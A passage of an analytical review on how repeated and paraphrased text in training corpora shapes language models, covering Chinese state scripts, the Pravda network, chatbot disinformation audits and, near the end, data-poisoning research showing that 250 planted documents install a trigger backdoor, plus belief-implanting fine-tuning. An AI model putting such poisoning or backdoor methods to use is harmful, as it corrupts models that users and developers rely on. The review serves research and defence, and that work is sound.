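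Paraphrases have a large advantage over copies when the model is trained on little besides the facts and the rewording changes both the sentence order and the clues that precede each fact. The advantage is moderate in models of at least 7 billion parameters when the same few documents fill a good part of every small batch. With large batches, or with copies spread out, paraphrases do about as well as copies. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they can do slightly worse.

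### How closely this resembles the web

All of these experiments present the facts far more densely than a web corpus does. In the Pennsylvania team's main runs, the documents and the texts derived from them made up about 40 percent of every batch. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, give a better guide to how many exposures a model needs. They trained models with 360 million parameters from scratch on about 7.2 billion tokens of educational web text, into which they mixed 2,048 invented facts, for example that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. Allen-Zhu and Li had found five rewordings sufficient, but Gaber and colleagues wrote 200 to 300 short texts per fact, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, to better resemble the real web.

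The models then answered four-choice questions about the facts. In English, accuracy was 34 percent for facts they had never read. It climbed quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at about 96 percent near 1,000 exposures. The experiment shows that a small model can learn facts from a few hundred exposures to varied texts scattered through ordinary web pages. It did not test identical copies, so how much the variety of the texts contributed is unknown.

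The next table compares how far apart the exposures were, assuming that they were evenly spread. It includes Hubble, where the copies were identical.

| Experiment | Exposures | Tokens from one exposure to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Huang and colleagues, batches of 64 | Up to 20 copies or 40 paraphrases before the decline | 260,000 |
| Lee, Huang and colleagues, original training settings | 100 | 4.2 million |
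| Gaber and colleagues | 1,000 | 7 million |
| Gaber and colleagues | 20 | 360 million |
| Chang and colleagues | 10 | 420 million |
| Hubble, corpus of 500 billion tokens | 16 | 31 billion |
| An article in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 10 | 1.5 trillion |

No team compared copies with paraphrases at anything close to the spacing in the last two rows. Chang and colleagues' slopes suggest that facts learned from paraphrases would be retained better over long gaps, but those figures are extrapolated. Copies stopped helping after about 20 exposures in the densest setting in the table, which doesn't mean that a model would get worse at recalling a fact after seeing an article 20 times over the course of pretraining.

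Gaber and colleagues also found a limit to how far variation helps. They gave models some facts in English and some in Arabic, and measured how much reading a fact in one language helped with questions in the other. In the 360-million-parameter model, reading a fact in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much as reading it in the same language, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and 5.9 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic.

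To find the cause, they trained a model on two copies of English that were the same except that every token had a different number in the second copy. The model learned each copy well, but facts it learned from one did not transfer to the other. Paraphrases in one language share the tokens for names and common words, which the model can use to connect them, but English and Arabic texts share almost none. So although all the translations of a state broadcaster's story can remain in FineWeb2, a model may treat the English and Arabic versions more like separate stories than like repeats of one.

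## Chinese government scripts reprinted across newspapers

A real campaign can combine copying and rewording, which the experiments with invented facts treated as alternatives. Chinese state news is the best-documented case. The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party writes articles and directs newspapers to print them. Dozens of papers may print the same text on the same day, and its phrases then appear in government documents and on unrelated websites.

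In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a deduplicated training corpus for this wording, tested whether commercial models could recite it, and trained a smaller model on it to see whether that changed its answers.

### Half a million scripted articles

The study builds on earlier work in which Waight, Yuan and others traced 530,694 newspaper articles to scripts from the central government. These were roughly one in 19 of the about 10 million articles they had collected from party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The team used the texts to infer which articles were scripted, so some labels may be wrong. After removing duplicates and unusable text, the researchers had 423,134 scripted articles. They added 198,693 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the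 app, reportedly with the Publicity Department.

Waight and colleagues compared both sets with the Chinese part of CulturaX, in which they counted 189.5 million documents. CulturaX is an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023, *CulturaX*) built it by merging two older collections, mC4 and OSCAR, which both come from Common Crawl.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first split each document into words and then listed every run of five. It scored pairs of documents by cosine similarity. If each run counts once, this is the number of shared runs divided by the geometric mean of the two documents' totals:

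cos(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

A CulturaX document counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any state article. Two 1,000-word pages reach 0.2 if they share about 200 words of continuous text. To choose this cutoff, the researchers had two assistants read sample pairs and judge whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6 percent and the other in 94.8 percent, so some of the weakest matches are probably coincidences.

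About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The rate was similar for pages that mention soccer or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent for pages that mention political leaders or institutions. It was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. About a quarter of the pages that mention plenums in a model's Chinese web training data would therefore share substantial wording with state articles.

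Overall, the paper finds 41 times as many documents with state-coordinated wording as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. It identifies the first group by matching wording and the second by web address, so the comparison leaves out Wikipedia text that other sites have copied. The paper also reports a fairer test, which matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles to the corpus with the same rule. Only 0.13 percent of documents matched, which makes state-coordinated wording about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

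### Where the matching pages came from

Waight and colleagues found that most of the matching pages share only some sections with a state article, rather than reprinting it in full. Many combine several unrelated items. When the assistants judged whether both texts in a pair had the same main subject, their most common answer was that at least one text had no main subject.

Only 12.2 percent of the pages were on a known government or news site, though that is higher than the 7.6 percent for all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua, the state news agency, and the central government's site, but also a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. These ten account for less than 1 percent of the matches, so the wording is spread across a great many sites.

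As in the audit of FineWeb, deduplication may make official sites look less important than they are, because the copy it keeps may be on another site. The researchers mention this problem for Wikipedia but not for newspapers. They also warn that their list of news sites is incomplete and that 12.2 percent is probably too low.

The study suggests two ways for state wording to reach the corpus. Common Crawl may save pages from sites required to print the scripts, or the party's standard wording may spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering it. The second is probably more common, according to the study. Many of the 3.1 million pages may therefore come from people who write like officials, not from reprinted scripts, which would make the study weaker evidence about republication. A publisher without a state's control of newspapers and official language could not easily make its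 wording spread this way.

### Why the filters left the text in

To deduplicate CulturaX, Nguyen and colleagues first ran MinHash on 5-grams, treating documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more as duplicates, and then removed documents that shared a web address. They ran both steps on all the text in a language at once. Much of the state media in FineWeb survived because the search for duplicates was limited to one snapshot, but this does not explain why the state wording survived in CulturaX. In Chinese, MinHash reduced 258 million documents to 222 million, and the address check left 219 million.

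The text survived deduplication because the two teams set very different thresholds, and because MinHash gives a low similarity score to pages that share a passage but are otherwise different. The table shows what happens to two 1,000-word pages that share one continuous passage.

| Words in the shared passage | Cosine similarity | Jaccard similarity | Match for Waight and colleagues (0.2) | Duplicate in CulturaX (0.8) |
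|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.11 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |

CulturaX will keep two pages of equal length that share anywhere from a fifth to almost nine tenths of their text.

Near-duplicate removal can leave both copies of a script in the data even when two sites reprint it in full. If each site adds 100 words of its own to a 500-word script, such as links and a notice to readers, the pages share 500 of 700 words, a similarity of about 0.71, and both stay. If each adds only 50 words, the similarity is 0.83 and one page is removed. If a site puts the script in a 3,000-word round-up of the day's news, the similarity between that page and a plain reprint is only 0.17. Nguyen and colleagues deleted short lines from the ends of pages, which removes some of this surrounding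 text and makes reprints easier to catch.

The threshold may have been looser in Chinese than these figures suggest. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify what counts as one unit of a 5-gram in a language without spaces. If their program split the text only at punctuation, each clause would count as one word. A page would then have few 5-grams, and changing one character would alter up to five of them.

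Removing documents with the same web address could do little about wording repeated across so many sites. It also couldn't work properly everywhere, because two of the five source collections, which hold about a quarter of the Chinese documents, lack reliable addresses, according to the team's project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

Nguyen and colleagues report that the builders of mC4 had already applied a finer filter, which removed lines that repeat across documents. Yet mC4 has the highest match rate of the five collections, at 2.1 percent. This is probably because a filter for whole lines misses a passage if one site breaks its paragraphs differently or puts the passage inside a longer sentence.

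### Whether a search for repeated passages would have helped

Nguyen and colleagues do not describe any exact-substring deduplication. That step, with the usual minimum match of 50 tokens, would have found any long passage that two pages share word for word, such as a 200-word extract from a speech.

But two pages can also reach a cosine of 0.2 by sharing many short phrases. A 20-word phrase contains 16 runs of five words, so ten such phrases contain 160, enough for two 800-word pages to match. One of the team's examples of a 20-word phrase has 36 Chinese characters. If each character is about one token, that phrase is too short for the search to find, and ten phrases of that length would all stay in place. The Olmo 3 team's 500-byte minimum would leave even longer phrases in place, because a Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so 500 bytes is about 167 characters.

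The matching rule treats long passages and collections of short phrases alike, so the share of the 3.1 million pages that a passage search would have cleaned is unknown. If the scripts spread mainly through standard phrasing, as Waight and colleagues think, the search would have missed much of the scripted text. It would also have missed long passages in which an editor had changed a word every sentence or two.

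### What commercial models could recite

The makers of GPT and Claude don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized state wording. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorized if the normalized edit distance between the two was below 0.4, meaning that changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

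The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases, many of which are legal notices that appear across the web. The researchers estimated that the state phrases are harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so easy guesses don't explain the result.

The team chose common, distinctive phrases, which are the most likely to be memorized, so the rates don't measure how much of the state's output a model has memorized. Some of the completed phrases are strings of party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", which a model could have learned from any official notice.

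A second test is better evidence that models trained on the news articles themselves. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles whose text had run in at least 30 newspapers on a single day, and chose three consecutive sentences at random from each. Given the first half of a passage, at least one model produced a near copy of the rest in 37 cases, or 0.6 percent. Claude Opus produced 26 near copies and GPT-4o produced nine. When given a passage about a cut in Chinese interest rates in May 2015, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each continued it with the correct new rates, 5.1 percent for loans and 2.25 percent for deposits. Other cases are weaker evidence because they come from condolence messages that follow a fixed form, and a model that has learned the form can produce a near copy without having been trained on that message.

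Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model needed about 16 copies of a passage to recite it. Larger models need fewer, but the passages that the commercial models recited probably still appeared more than once or twice in the training data. The copies may have come from Xinhua reports that many other sites carry.

### Training a model on the scripts

The recitation tests don't show whether state wording changes a model's opinions. To test that, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic, year and length. The third was CulturaX pages that overlapped little with state articles. They saved a version of each model after every 6,400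 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

They then asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training. If the added documents made no difference, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was judged more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. All three sets of documents made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

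The paper illustrates this with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on 64,000 CulturaX pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripts also answered no and called China a democracy.

The project page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that the effect also spread to other languages, most of all to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts hardly transfer between languages that share few tokens.

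The 6,400 articles came from many different scripts. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the experiment used 41,517 scripted articles. The 6,499 most widely reprinted ones, about one in six, belong to 1,788 clusters, an average of 3.6 articles each. If the training order was random, the first 6,400 articles would include about 1,000 from this group, probably from several hundred different scripts. The remaining articles came from scripts that fewer papers printed on one day, so they should contain fewer near-copies. The full run of 64,000 examples exceeds the number of articles, so the researchers must have reused articles or split long ones.

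So the part of the run that produced the 80 percent figure used mostly different articles in the same official language, plus some near-copies. The experiment doesn't show what repeating one article thousands of times would do.

### Whether consistent wording helps

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences a model most when it publishes a great deal of one kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in the institution's own country. They argue that consistent phrasing makes the material easy for a model to learn.

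The Llama 2 results are compatible with this. The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar topics in the same years, and the scripted ones had more influence. But besides being more consistent than other state news, a script may praise the government more, leave out more awkward facts or answer criticism more directly, and any of these could make a model's answers more favourable. A test of phrasing alone would need two sets of articles with the same claims, one in fixed wording and one in varied wording, and none of the three sets provides that.

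In the earlier experiments, identical copies raised recall faster at first, but new explanations of the same material taught more. Official Chinese text has some of both kinds of repetition, since a set phrase stays the same while the articles around it change. Document-level deduplication keeps these articles, so the phrase appears in many contexts in the training data, which could help a model learn when to use it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

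### How far the results reach

Waight and colleagues present the Llama 2 experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they acknowledge that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The model was trained on the state articles last, and models tend to retain recent text best. The added pretraining used only these articles, whereas matching pages make up about one in 2,300 documents in CulturaX. To save computing time, the team trained only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results, but the repetition shares most of these limits.

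The evidence for commercial models is indirect. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions. In a comparison of 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media when the question was in the country's own language.

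These differences may have other causes. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, and censorship could contribute by removing critical pages, even if no scripted ones were added. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. That control includes censorship, so even if they are right, the audits can't show how much of the effect comes from reprinted scripts.

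Their count of state text also covers only some of the articles that the government scripts or selects, and almost none of the writing it influences indirectly, so they consider 1.64 percent too low. Match rates were higher when they compared a sample of the corpus with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts of the state television news. But those sources also contain ordinary news, and match rates rose even for pages about soccer and the weather, so the higher rates partly reflect how much of the Chinese web reuses agency copy on any subject.

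## Pravda, Doppelgänger and RT: which published texts a model could complete

The commercial models that recited Chinese government scripts had trained on data that outsiders can't inspect, but outsiders can check whether Common Crawl had saved a text before a model's training data ended, and how many times. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did this in April 2026 for several Russian and Chinese influence operations. It then tested whether a large open model could continue their texts. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, the model reproduced almost word for word an article that the crawler had saved at least 17 times, but nothing from a site with nearly 10,000 saved pages.

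### Millions of reposts

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that collect items from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, translate many of them by machine and repost them. The sites, such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Trump.News-Pravda.com, target more than 80 countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The German edition has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, and 80 percent of its sources are Telegram channels, according to an analysis by the broadcaster NDR described in Volný's Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

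DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* found that the Pravda network automatically reuses the same content across regions. Deduplication should therefore remove most of the reposts in any one language, and the copy it keeps may be the original from RT or another outlet. It does not remove the translations, but Gaber and colleagues found that facts transfer poorly between languages.

### The claim that the network targets AI models

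The American Sunlight Project popularized the idea in early 2025 that the Pravda network writes for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Its announcement was fairly cautious, saying that the network's content was likely flooding training data. Others made stronger claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, present the deliberate targeting of chatbots as confirmed in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. DFRLab calls the intention almost certain. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network with DFRLab, claims in *“Pravda” Network* that the network both aims to pollute language models and succeeds.

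Most of the evidence for the intention is indirect. Most of the network's pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to The Decoder, but an automated network costs little to run even if nobody reads it. The English site also gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, as sites that want search traffic commonly do. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The Czech article, however, names Yevgeny Shevchenko, a Crimean web developer whom the EU sanctioned in July 2025, as the network's founder and operator, and describes Dougan as probably involved in part of the AI effort.

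There is more direct evidence about another Russian operation. Bloomberg reported in 2026 on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that Western governments link to the Doppelgänger operation. One document describes 200,000 web pages created for a project aimed at Germany and sets a goal of using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. The document shows only what the contractor promised, which it had reason to exaggerate.

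### Seventeen captures and ten thousand pages

DFRLab first searched Common Crawl for pages from each operation. It then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and compared the continuation with the real text. DFRLab chose a base model, which has finished pretraining but has not been trained further to act as a chatbot, because that further training hides what a model would otherwise produce. The model's training data ends in December 2023, so this method can't test texts published later.

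| Text | What Common Crawl held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News (RRN), a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Press release of March 2023 from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Archived, number of captures not given | Almost word for word |
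| Article pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without article text | Nothing reproduced |
| Pravda's English site | 37 articles as late as November 2024 | Too recent to test |

Only the Glassbridge result has a clear cause. Those sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running that code, so it stored the pages without their articles, and republishing the articles in the same way would not have changed this. DFRLab spot-checked several of these pages and found no article text in any of them.

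DFRLab attributes the RT result to the article's heavy presence in Common Crawl, and takes the RRN result to show that archiving a text doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. That is true in general, but the failed completion doesn't prove it, because Llama may have trained on RRN's articles without learning them well enough to repeat them. In Hubble, a few copies of a text affected the model, but too weakly for it to recite the text.

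### What could explain the difference

The 17 are captures of one RT article, while the 10,000 are saved pages from the whole RRN site. If the crawler saved each RRN article only once or twice, the RT article had many more copies than any of them. Kandpal and colleagues found that models almost never produced a passage that occurred once in training, so a model might be unable to recite any of RRN's 10,000 pages. DFRLab doesn't report how many times each RRN article was captured, so it's unclear whether this happened.

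This explanation works only if many of the 17 captures survived Meta's cleaning. DFRLab notes that Meta runs its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring, but doesn't examine them. Common Crawl releases at most about one snapshot a month, so some snapshots must have held the article more than once, and a pipeline that keeps one copy per snapshot would have left 12 at most. A pipeline that searches all snapshots together, or keeps one version of each web address, could have left a single copy. The captures would then poorly explain the completion, unless a model 50 times the size of Hubble's largest can memorize an article from very few exposures.

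Copies on other sites could have exposed a model to the same text more times. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Such a repost can survive near-duplicate removal if the site adds enough text of its own. Extra copies are even more likely for the CGTN release, because companies pay press release services to place one text on many sites. DFRLab treats the model's completion of the release as evidence that material on Glassbridge's sites reached the model. But its illustration of the release comes from PR Newswire, a large commercial service, so the model could have learned the text there or from any outlet that carried it.

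Wide quotation is a weaker explanation for the RT result. The biolab story was popular, and people who repeated or debunked it may have quoted the article. A model could learn a few sentences from quotations, but it could not easily learn a whole article in the right order that way, which points to full or nearly full copies. Repeated short text better explains another of DFRLab's results, in which the model was given the name of a PR firm that Glassbridge's sites had featured and supplied the firm's phone number and web address. A firm's press releases usually end with the same contact details, so those details can appear in training data many times even if deduplication keeps only one copy of each release.

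Quality filters could have removed RRN and kept RT, since RRN belonged to a covert operation while RT employs professional journalists. But a filter by web address would be at least as likely to exclude RT, which the EU has sanctioned, as RRN, and would miss reposts on other sites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist of propaganda sites on 2,183 search results labelled by trained readers. The list missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because such pages also appear on mainstream sites.

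The audit can't separate these causes. It also describes only one RT article and one CGTN release in detail, and doesn't say how many other texts the researchers tried. One successful completion shows that a model has memorized that text, but not how common memorized texts are. A stronger test would use many RT and RRN articles, grouped by number of captures and by how many other sites carried them. It would also measure the model's loss on each article, to detect memorization too weak for the model to recite the text.

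### Pravda's pages arrived later

Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this volume of propaganda to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. It supports its general warning with an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents did not resemble ordinary news articles.

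Forty thousand pages are few for a web corpus, and most would probably be filtered out before training. The Olmo 3 team's final mix included about one in 80 of the documents it started with. At that rate, 500 of the 40,000 pages would remain. The share could be lower for reposts, because the pipeline may already hold the same text from another site, or higher if the quality filters favor news prose. Five hundred pages could still matter on an obscure subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

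An earlier count is far higher, but it probably includes many pages from outside the network. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associates with Pravda. He did not analyse English pages, but still found nearly 2 million pages from 2024 alone. About two thirds of the pages were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and the count begins in 2013. Ukraine and Slovakia each have a well-known newspaper with "Pravda" in its name, and including either would produce this pattern. Brandizzi judged only 2.68 percent of the documents to be hardcore propaganda.

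He also checked Nemotron, a filtered training corpus from NVIDIA, and found 30 documents per million from these domains in its high-quality part but 2 per million in its low-quality part. He takes this as a failure of the filters. If ordinary newspapers account for many of the pages, the filters may have worked as intended. Even for real Pravda pages, a filter that scores writing quality would be unlikely to reject a competent translation of a news agency report.

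Some developers remove the network by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Its developers knew of no earlier model built this way. Excluding the sites doesn't remove claims that writers elsewhere have taken from them. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, of which 922 were in Russian and 133 in English. Most led to crimea-news.com, one of the oldest sites in the network. A Wikipedia editor who cites such a site usually restates the claim in new words, so deduplication doesn't match the two texts. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia over ordinary web pages.

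### NewsGuard's audit and the reply

The best-known evidence that the Pravda network affects AI comes from a test of finished chatbots. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false narratives that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, using three styles of question, for a total of 450 answers. Sadeghi and Blachez reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder reported that they debunked the claims 48.2 percent of the time and gave no clear answer in the other 18.2 percent of cases. Seven of the ten linked directly to Pravda articles, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet.

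The 33 percent figure comes from questions about falsehoods that NewsGuard picked because the network spread them, so it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. It also doesn't show how the claims got into the answers. NewsGuard referred to the data that chatbots retrieve, which means live search, but many later accounts treated the result as evidence about training.

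Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions, and mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to assess without the coded answers, since NewsGuard did count debunked claims separately.

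For their own test in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Of the 416 answers, 34, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site, and almost all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support a falsehood. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

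How often the answers linked to Pravda depended on the prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, and 14 of their 160 answers linked to Pravda. Another five copied very specific details from Pravda stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia, and their 160 answers contained 20 links to Pravda. The last three covered broad falsehoods that major outlets had already debunked, and none of their 96 answers linked to Pravda.

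Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. If only Pravda has covered a subject, a chatbot's search will return Pravda's articles. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links to Pravda on all kinds of subjects, and that Pravda doesn't seem to target these voids, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

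Their evidence supports search as the main route, but it doesn't exclude deliberate flooding. An operation that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many small subjects, whether or not it chose them. Lawfare attributes such answers to both data voids and deliberate grooming, and Riddle argues that the two audits don't contradict each other. The two sides disagree mainly about intent and about how often real users ask such questions, which neither audit measured. The sample is small, and Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

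Neither test switched search off, so neither shows what the models had learned in training. Training is an unlikely source for English answers in early 2025, since DFRLab later found that Common Crawl had held only 37 articles from Pravda's English site a few months earlier. Companies with their own crawlers could have collected more.

### Newer audits

Maristany de las Casas, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked four chatbots in five languages about the war in Ukraine and published the results in October 2025. About 18 percent of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or related sites, but only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. In NDR's test, chatbots named Pravda as a source for 2 of 30 questions.

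NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, once neutrally and once as if the narrative were true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and they let a falsehood pass unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did. This result is better than that of NewsGuard's 2025 audit, though the two tests used different narratives and scoring.

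*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index [GDI], October 2026) seems to find the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers. But GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets don't, whereas NewsGuard's researchers had fact-checked all of NPR's narratives. The 70 percent also includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 48 percent of Mistral's and 28 percent of Claude's presented it as true.

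One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Of Mistral's eight answers, some stated that Russia had taken the village, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and some reported no evidence for it. Claude cited a Russian report from July 2026 and added that it could find no independent confirmation. A report that recent almost certainly came from search rather than training.

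GDI also tried removing known sources by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included one of these sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. Claude's answers agreed with the false claim 10 times in one condition and 13 times in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. Claude could presumably still find the same claims on other sites.

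## Collections of many different documents with one message

Pravda's sites mostly repost text from other outlets, so near-duplicate removal can filter out much of what they publish. More would remain if a publisher published many different texts with the same message. Several experiments show that such collections can affect a model, and in the best known, 250 documents were enough.

### 250 documents and a trigger

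In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to find out how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In this case, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each planted document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens.

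The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest sizes at half and at double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, compared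 with the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted documents made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data, and success again depended on how many of them the model had read, almost regardless of the percentage. The model needed more planted documents when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because it has to be updated on such text a certain number of separate times. Further training on clean data, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened the backdoor.

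DFRLab cites this study in its warning about Pravda and calls full retraining the only remedy for a model that has absorbed harmful content, but the German backdoor faded under ordinary further training. The experiments also did not show that the backdoors changed which claims the models treated as true. The models wrote normally without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues did not ask them whether any claim was true. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

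A backdoor trigger is a string that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so almost nothing else in the corpus affects what the model learns to produce after it. Documents making a false claim about the war in Ukraine compete with everything else the corpus contains about the war. The number of documents needed to instil a belief should therefore vary with the claim, and there is no reason to expect it to be 250.

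The study still matters for deduplication. If a text's effect depended only on its share of the corpus, 250 copies would be negligible whether or not a developer removed 249 of them. If the effect depends on the number of documents, deduplication decides whether a publisher reaches that number. It removes most of the 250 copies but keeps 250 different texts. Any two of the study's planted documents shared little beyond the trigger, far too little for MinHash to match them.

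Souly and colleagues added their documents directly to the training data, so the documents never went through filtering. They contained strings of random tokens, which quality filters are designed to remove. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that outsiders could post text on other people's sites and get enough of it through one open pipeline to exceed known poisoning thresholds, but the study did not plant any text on live sites.

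The result is also in tension with Hubble, where models memorized planted passages less in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution across a fourfold range of corpus sizes. Perhaps models retain a single rule shown in every planted document more easily than the wording of a passage. Their measure may also be too coarse to detect a modest weakening of the effect, since the successful runs far exceeded the threshold.

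### Teaching a model something false

Synthetic document fine-tuning, which an Anthropic team published in April 2025, is the closest thing to a controlled campaign of many different texts with one message. It further trains a finished model on machine-written documents that are all written as if the same claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to instil 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and then measured the depth of each belief.

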